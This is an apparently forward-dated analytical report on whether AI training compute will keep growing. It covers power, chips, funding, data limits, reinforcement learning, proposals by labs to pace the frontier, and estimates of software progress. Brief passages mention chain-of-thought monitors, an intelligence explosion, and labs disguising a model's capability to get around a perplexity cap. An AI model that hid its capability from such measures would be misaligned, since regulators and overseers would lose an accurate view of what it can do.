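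The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW. At the same growth rate, a single site would reach 6 GW in about two years. Announced capacity is a poor guide to working capacity, though. OpenAI's Stargate programme planned more than 9 GW by 2029, and in April 2026 it had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, with six more sites under construction.

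A company that can't get enough power at one site could spread a training run over several. In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expected developers to build campuses of several gigawatts first. In December its researchers argued in a newsletter that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Local shortages and shocks such as the 2026 war in Iran can still delay individual projects, but the case that power will be the first limit developers hit is weaker than it was in 2024.

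### Chips and the time it takes to build

Chip supply is growing fast, but more slowly than it did. Epoch AI estimates from sales data that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. There are hints of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, show up in its accounts. Google's chips are making up for some of the slowdown. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about two million H100 equivalents. The world's total was more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

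Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates the main trends and forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. It projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow only 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold over the five years. The two forecasts are compatible because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's chips in 2025, so the share could rise. Based on the report's figures, it would rise to about 39%, or to 13% if runs lasted three times as long.

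One lab would need a very large share of the world's chips for that. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to the list of findings in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Once a single run uses such a large share, that share can't rise much further. Growth in training compute would then have to slow to the pace of chip supply, roughly from fourfold to twofold or 2.5-fold a year, even if nothing went wrong.

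In another 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that scaling would slow sooner because larger projects take longer to build. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Once a lab's computers cost about $300 billion, chipmakers would need new factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once because the returns are so uncertain. Instead, they fund one stage and wait to see what it earns before funding the next, and they wait longer when construction takes longer.

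OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. On trend it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess, allowing for lead times, was around 2035. This forecast covers a lab's whole stock of compute, so a lab could keep its training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other uses. Compute for experiments would therefore get scarcer before growth in the largest training run slowed, which is the worse order for a lab that needs experiments to find better methods.

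Epoch AI also gave reasons to doubt the forecast. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, companies can seek permits before they have the money, and a government in a hurry could shorten the queue further. The labs' spending has not slowed so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth the forecast started from. Both labs are also growing faster than the supply of new chips, so they must be taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely.

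Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI asked in a newsletter whether a compute crunch was coming, because demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But it later found that capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold, because newer hardware is better suited to that work. A lab that can serve its users with fewer chips has more left for experiments.

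### Money

The compute in a training system grows with two things, the money a lab spends on it and the computing power that each dollar buys. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post by the forum writer Vladimir Nesov, separates the two to work out what happens when spending stops rising. A system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024. The Abilene site, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. The cost of a system was thus growing about 2.35-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing power every year, so compute grew

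2.35 × 1.4 ≈ 3.3-fold a year.

Over the longer period from 2022 to 2026, Nesov put the growth at 3.55-fold. On this trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably impossible without a transformative commercial success. *AI in 2030* gives a much lower figure for 2030, about $200 billion, or close to 1% of US GDP, and describes this as justifiable if AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year.

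If spending stops growing, only the factor of 1.4 a year remains. Nesov calculates that training systems would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Commenters on the post thought this too pessimistic. One argued that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if demand weakened. Nesov's figures suggest that removing those margins altogether would bring the 2050 date forward by less than three years, because the saving happens only once. Another commenter estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year from chip production rather than budgets, assuming 1.3-fold growth in output and 1.2-fold growth in performance. Either rate would be a severe slowdown from the fourfold annual growth that labs are used to.

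Funding for AI expansion already appears to depend on outside investors. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money to keep expanding at the same rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and listed on the stock market in November.

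Nesov's estimate puts the slowdown around 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's own budget forecasts, which Whitfill and colleagues used in their projections, show growth slowing from about 2028, and Epoch AI's lead-time argument implies that growth will fall behind its trend before 2030. These forecasts are not independent, because they all start from spending levels in 2024 and 2025 and assume that investors will balk at some point. The slowdown will come later if revenue keeps tripling, and it could come sooner than any of these dates if investors lose confidence.

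### Text, and why sparse models need more of it

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and that this would grow by half by 2030. Much of that text is low quality. The same year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated that the stock of usable public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. *AI in 2030* concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole would not, since labs can add images, video and synthetic data.

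These estimates depend on how many tokens a model needs, and Nesov argues that current designs need far more than people had assumed. The compute for a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights that work on each token and D is the number of tokens. For any amount of compute there is a best ratio, r, of tokens to active weights. Substituting D = r × N gives

D = √(C × r / 6).

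DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* study found a ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. Meta measured 40 for its larger Llama 3 model. Both figures are for dense models, in which every weight works on every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they have a large number of specialised blocks of weights, only a few of which are active for each token. Sparse models reach a lower loss for the same compute, but a January 2025 paper found that they need more data to do so. A model with one eighth of its weights active needs about three times as many tokens per active weight as a dense model, and one with one thirty-second active needs about six times as many. Starting from Meta's 40, the ratios become 120 and 240 tokens per active weight. The table gives the number of tokens the formula then requires.

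| Training compute | Dense model | 1/8 of weights active | 1/32 of weights active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 26 trillion | 45 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 160 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 580 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov expected a lab to be able to train at 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and at 5 × 10^28 in 2028 or 2029. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held an estimated 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. A lab can train a model on the same text several times. A 2023 paper found that up to about five passes work nearly as well as fresh text, with some benefit up to about fifteen. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens come to 200 trillion, half of what the sparsest model would need in 2026. By 2028, even fourteen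 passes through 100 trillion tokens would barely be enough. Nesov calls this shortage the data wall.

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that 400 trillion tokens would support a run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP, while Nesov's sparse model uses up the same 400 trillion tokens at 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of this fifteenfold difference comes from the different numbers of tokens per active weight.

The limit on data takes hold gradually, however. A lab short of text can train a denser model, which needs 160 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, though the lab then gets less from its chips. It can also stay with smaller training runs. Below 10^26 FLOP, the size of most 2026 Claude models, even the sparsest model in the table needs at most 63 trillion tokens, fewer than two passes through a collection like Llama 4 Scout's.

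The value of a stock of text also depends on its content as well as its token count. One commenter on Nesov's post suspected that very large collections already explain the same facts many times, so repeating the data would help less than the 2023 paper's experiments, on under a trillion tokens, suggested. Another pointed to that paper's finding that training on a filtered half of the data twice gave a better model than training on all of it once. Patel and Han found in small training runs that improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Choosing text well therefore gets more out of a fixed stock, and some of the methods for choosing it come from studying models.

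### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the data limit because models train on their own attempts at problems. Labs need problems with checkable answers, but each one can yield thousands of attempts, so labs can use compute to produce training data. *AI in 2030* relies on this when it argues that human-written data could grow much more slowly while compute keeps scaling.

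In 2025 Nesov doubted that this would work for long, because he thought reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities the model had already gained in pretraining. He cited two papers. In one, fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked examples brought a model close to the level of models trained with full reinforcement learning. In the other, models tried each problem many times and succeeded if any attempt was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few tries, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 tries, depending on the test. If that held in general, the pretrained model would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve, so a shortage of text would limit reinforcement learning too.

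OpenAI's record since then suggests that any such ceiling is high. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously, mainly through later training stages. These gains don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones, but either way, a lab that is running out of text can keep improving its models for years without lowering its loss.

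Problems with checkable answers may become the next scarce input. Writing good ones takes skilled people, and data companies already sell them to labs. The web grows at its own pace, but the supply of these problems depends on how much labs pay and how well AI models can write them.

### Whether more scale still pays

Others expect scaling to slow because it no longer brings enough in return. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

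OpenAI's loss figures give him some support up to that date, since even GPT-4.5, a much larger model, was only a modest improvement. But Cotra and Denain found that the loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining still has room to improve. However, the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls that unlikely.

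The acceleration may not come from more compute, which was the subject of Sutskever's claim. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov calculated that a site like Abilene could handle a run eight times that size in 2026. Labs disclose little, so larger runs may exist, but Anthropic has advanced the frontier with runs far smaller than its hardware allows. Labs may already be choosing to increase the size of their largest runs more slowly than the supply of chips is growing.

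Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects rapid progress to continue. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he predicts what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within a few years. By "the end of the exponential" he means that AI is close to that level, not that scaling has failed.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Until 2026, most forecasts treated regulation as one of several things that might interrupt the trend. Since September 2026, the heads of leading labs have been proposing that the labs themselves slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Its plan has three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination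 with China while the United States keeps its export controls.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned this into an outline for legislation, which includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause because he considers it infeasible and thinks it would let authoritarian states get ahead. Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a frontier-advancing model in research on improving later ones, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

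A waiting period of this kind holds back AI labour but doesn't restrict compute or data. Human researchers can keep working with older models and running experiments, so a lab could make good use of the time by working out why its current methods succeed.

Pachocki's proposal, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), would limit the result of pretraining. Its example of a milestone that would let labs go beyond a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7.

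The immediate difficulty with limiting pre-training perplexity is comparing labs. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. With invented figures, if one lab divides a text into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.70 each, another that predicts the text equally well but divides it into 1,300 tokens will report 0.54. Counting the loss per character would remove this distortion, but labs could still distort the measure deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it is. They think the proposal is good, but less good than others.

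Kaplan objects that labs would respond to a limit on loss by turning to whatever it doesn't restrict. As Lorica summarises the objection, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. They could also save up improvements they aren't yet allowed to use, and so be ready to train a much better model as soon as the limit rises.

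In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose restricting research compute instead. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI progress. Labs would regularly disclose how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to improve capabilities. The chips this frees would go to serving customers and to safety research. In their illustration of a lab today, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

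None of these proposals is binding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of autumn 2026 commits labs to developing safety standards, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested using perplexity in that work. A binding limit seems more likely than it did a year ago, but its form is undecided.

### Four scenarios

These forecasts lead to four scenarios, which differ in what slows. The growth rates in the table are rough, and the last column covers new human-written text for pretraining.

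| Scenario | Largest training run | Research compute | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | can grow 4× to 5× a year | grows 2× to 4× a year | enough, with substitutes |
| Supply-limited slowdown | slows a year or two later | slows first, towards 1.4× to 1.6× a year | enough |
| Data-limited slowdown | pretraining slows, reinforcement learning can grow | keeps growing | stops growing |
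| Agreed cap | stays at the limit | keeps growing, unless the cap covers it | enough |

*Continued scaling* means that chips, power and money keep growing at about their present rates. This is the most likely course until about 2028, judging by spending and chip sales. Labs do not have to use all the compute for larger training runs, and in 2026 at least one did not.

In a *supply-limited slowdown*, chips, power or money stop growing fast enough, so growth in compute for experiments, training and customers slows too. A shortage of money is the most likely cause, and would come between 2028 and the early 2030s if AI revenue falls short. Experiments lose compute first because a lab can protect its flagship training run by taking chips from them.

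In a *data-limited slowdown*, a lab has plenty of chips but no new text worth pretraining on. Human text will probably run short for the largest sparse models within a few years. Whether that slows capability gains depends on whether synthetic data, reinforcement learning and better data selection can make up for the shortage, and the evidence since 2025 suggests they can.

An *agreed cap* is a limit that labs or governments set on purpose, on either the compute or the loss of the largest training run. The basic version doesn't limit research compute. A cap like Larsen and Dean's instead cuts experiments without limiting the size of the final run, so it resembles the early part of a supply-limited slowdown.

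## What released models show about gains that need little extra compute

If a cap or a shortage stopped training runs from growing, developers would have to get more out of runs of the same size. They have been doing that for years while also scaling up, and the models they release show some of the gains. When a new model matches an older one that used ten times the training compute, the savings must come from better algorithms or data. Researchers use such comparisons to estimate the rate of software progress, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that outsiders had until then had to guess.

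### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler method fixes a level of capability, such as a score of 50% on a particular test, and follows the least training compute that reaches it. If that minimum was C₁ at time t₁ and C₂ at time t₂, with time in years, efficiency has grown each year by a factor of

(C₁ / C₂)^(1/(t₂ − t₁)).

Suppose the first model to reach a given level of capability used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and two years later another reached it with 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed would have fallen 36-fold in two years, or sixfold a year.

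The method only requires a researcher to judge that two models are equally capable, without saying how much better one model is than another. This helps because no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts such measures with degrees Celsius, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat.

The drawback is a lack of data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each trend line runs through only a handful of models. With so few models, short gaps between releases produce absurd estimates. If two equally capable models come out a month apart and the later one used a fifth of the compute, the formula gives an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate of that size as an obvious outlier. The more sensible estimates it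 collected for pretraining still range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models at once, for example

capability = a + b × (ln C + g × t),

where C is training compute, t is the release date in years, b is the gain in capability when ln C rises by one, and g is the growth rate of software. The fit shows how much capability rises with compute (b) and how much it rises each year among models with equal compute (b × g). Dividing the second number by the first gives g. With invented figures, if a unit of ln C is worth 5 points and models gain 9 points a year at equal compute, g is 1.8, and efficiency grows by e^1.8, or about sixfold a year. If a unit of ln C is really worth 8 points, the answer drops to threefold.

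Errors in b are likely because labs differ. One such study assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given date. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some algorithmic gains to compute and underestimates software progress. It overestimates software progress if labs with weak methods make up for them with very large training runs. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study's estimate, and its author, writing for Epoch AI, concedes that the criticism may be devastating.

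Both methods largely miss improvements in reinforcement learning, because labs publish too little about the compute they spend on it. They also overstate progress when developers tune models to do well on tests.

### The estimates

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the oldest widely used estimate of gains in compute efficiency, about threefold a year. It draws on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text. The compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The estimate covers only how well models predict text.

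For a broader measure, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values so that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

fitted the data as closely as possible. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73%. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

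The scale's single number can't describe a model completely. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the scale predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. But the scale tracks other evidence, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast later models catch up with a level that an earlier model reached. The December 2025 forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates rates from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, with rates between 16-fold and 26-fold at three of its capability levels. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the sixfold estimate, thought those three figures were reasonable or slightly high as a measure of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls. But he considered them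 an overestimate of algorithmic progress, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, to have seen the questions in training and to have learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

Catching up is also easier than going first, because a later model can learn from an earlier one. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the language model BERT's ability and took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. If the largest training runs stopped growing, developers could still use distillation to reproduce existing abilities with little compute, but they would have fewer stronger models to copy. The catch-up figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve in a slowdown.

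Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate covers all training compute, including reinforcement learning. The author calls the evidence shoddy but thinks it is enough to conclude that efficiency improves several-fold a year. One comparison behind that view needs few assumptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The gain in score is equivalent to a twofold to fivefold efficiency improvement each year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among similar models. Over five years, that compounds to roughly 32-fold to 3,000-fold.

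### Frontier models trained with under 10^26 FLOP

All these estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about training compute. In December 2026 Kaplan, like his colleague Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and he attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has also clarified that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning.

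That limit is less than three times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. If Anthropic had started from Llama's compute and followed the industry trend of fivefold growth a year, its 2026 models would have used about 10^27 FLOP.

Grok 4, the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, provides a rough minimum for the rate of progress in compute efficiency. GPT-5 outscored it in 2025, 2.65 to 2.51 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so any Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must be better than Grok 4. At least one such model used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute and came out at most sixteen months later, which implies that compute efficiency rose at least 3.3-fold a year. Part of that gain may reflect waste at xAI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs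 were already using.

Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, whose estimates of the data wall appear above, replied to backslashN that the biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He also revised his guess about the mid-sized Opus 4 models. With r tokens for each of N active weights, the compute formula becomes C = 6 × r × N². Nesov had assumed 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens for each, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now suspects about 450 billion weights and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The training text drops from 78 trillion tokens to 27 trillion, so a lab training at this size would also reach the data wall later than he had expected.

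Nesov also suspects that one later Opus model learned partly from the larger Mythos. If so, a run below 10^26 FLOP benefited from a larger run whose compute is not counted in its total.

An error of this size can change estimates of software progress. Suppose a researcher estimates that the compute needed for some capability fell 36-fold in two years, or sixfold a year, but has overestimated the later model's compute by a factor of four. The true fall is 144-fold, or twelvefold a year. If the researcher has overestimated both models' compute by the same factor, the errors cancel and sixfold is correct. Kaplan's statement is therefore a reason to raise the estimates only if outsiders' overestimates have grown over time.

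机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports a stronger claim from Kaplan that as AI research becomes more productive, a lab could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow itself down. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their rules for frontier models above that same amount. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects a lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

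### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

The two labs' published loss curves help show where the gains came from. Each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as publicly available.

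| Model | Pretraining loss, in its lab's units | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's November 2026 internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

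On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 0.74 units, or about sixteen months of progress at the usual pace. GPT-4.5 was much larger and predicted text better than either, yet it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025, with no change in loss.

These comparisons show that large gains do not require better pretraining. They don't show how much compute the gains took, because the loss curves leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning. The Claude models of 2026 are better evidence on that question, since their total of under 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers.

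The pace of overall progress also fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the shift towards reinforcement learning.

Pretraining also improved in 2026. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November reached 0.732. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Around the same time, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times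 as fast as before, so either the two labs improved in different ways or the measures behave differently.

METR estimated a four- to tenfold speed-up in OpenAI's loss but found no comparable speed-up in the capability index, 机器之心 reported. Loss and capability do not improve in a fixed ratio, as OpenAI's flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 had already suggested. This may partly explain why the estimate based on text prediction was threefold and the one based on benchmarks was sixfold.

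Even the details of the flat stretch are uncertain. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for this.

### How much of the progress is better data

A tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that training became about a million times as efficient between them. DeepSeek-V3 has sparse layers and newer variants of a few other components, but it is recognisably the same kind of network. Epoch AI finds it hard to see how such changes could account for a millionfold gain.

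Better data is one explanation, and the researcher Beren Millidge argues that it accounts for most software progress. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages. They now filter the text, adjust the mix of sources and add large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, as an example of how far this can go. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including problems for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, which employs people to write and grade training examples, had revenue of more than $1 billion by 2025.

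Patel and Han's training experiments, described in the previous section, support the idea but show much smaller gains. If their factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for model design multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, far below a million-fold. That is 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. However, small pretraining runs don't capture gains from reinforcement learning. They also don't capture efficiency gains that grow with the size of the run, which are the other leading explanation for fast software progress.

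Epoch AI gives weight to both explanations, but favours data for the most recent gains because capabilities kept improving while training compute grew little. However, it notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, so data may not account for as much as Millidge thinks.

If data does drive much of the progress, the most useful understanding of models may be knowing what they learn from which examples, more than knowing how to redesign the network. A lab can also improve its data without this knowledge, by hiring experts to write more of it or by training small models on many mixtures and using the best mixture. A shortage of money for experts or chips for testing mixtures would slow that kind of progress.

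### The experiments behind each release

Kaplan's disclosure weakens the premise, used in the reply to the spillover worry, that capability comes mainly from larger training runs. In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs that were small relative to the hardware it had. A cap on only the size of the final run would have slowed it only slightly. Something other than scale was producing the gains, and insight into models could have been part of it.

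Anthropic was not short of compute, though. Its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that a lab wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long, expensive run.

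A lab can use much more compute to improve its models without making its final training runs any larger. As a rough illustration, suppose a lab uses 10^26 FLOP for final runs and 9 × 10^26 for experiments in a year, which is the ratio one estimate gives for OpenAI in 2024. If its total compute grows fourfold the next year and its final runs stay the same size, compute for experiments grows to 39 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders who look only at the final run would see a better model trained with the same compute, and would miss that the lab used more than four times as much compute on experiments to find the training recipe.

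Released models therefore don't show whether software progress would continue if experiments became scarce. Software may improve at its own pace, or it may improve because labs run more experiments every year, in which case progress would slow if they ran fewer. Research compute grew throughout the period, so the record fits both explanations. AI labour grew as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of progress there.

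Released models also do not show how a lab found its improvements. The 10.5 points that Claude Sonnet gained at constant loss could have come from a careful study of why the earlier version failed, or from trying dozens of training recipes, of which one worked. Labs could learn more from their own records. For each change they adopted, they could count the trials that came before it and check whether that number fell after researchers worked out why a method succeeds. OpenAI and Anthropic did not include such counts in the figures they published.

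## Experiments on which efficiency gains survive at fixed compute

Released models combine the effects of better software, larger training runs and more experiments. Researchers can separate some of these effects by training pairs of models that differ in one respect and repeating the comparison at several sizes. An innovation that helps equally at every size keeps its value when training runs stop growing, but one that helps mainly at large sizes stops producing further gains.

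### Measuring the value of one change

In an ablation experiment, researchers add or remove one innovation in a training method and keep everything else the same. They then compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 10^18, the compute-equivalent gain is 1.5.

Often the researcher has trained both versions with the same compute and has two different losses instead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company built a model whose weights it publishes, explains how to convert them. The lab trains the old method at several sizes and fits a curve,

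L(C) = a × C^b + c,

where c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. It then works out how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's loss L, and divides by the compute C that the new method used:

gain = (1/C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b).

Suppose a is 100, b is −0.1 and c is 2. With 10^20 FLOP, the old method reaches a loss of 3.00. If the new method reaches 2.95 with the same compute, the old one would have needed 1.67 × 10^20 FLOP to match it, so the gain is 1.67. Because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, small errors in the loss can distort the measured gain. In this example, a random error of 0.01 in the loss changes the gain by about 10%. Reflection AI disregards any change of less than 5%, because chance differences between training runs can produce changes that small.

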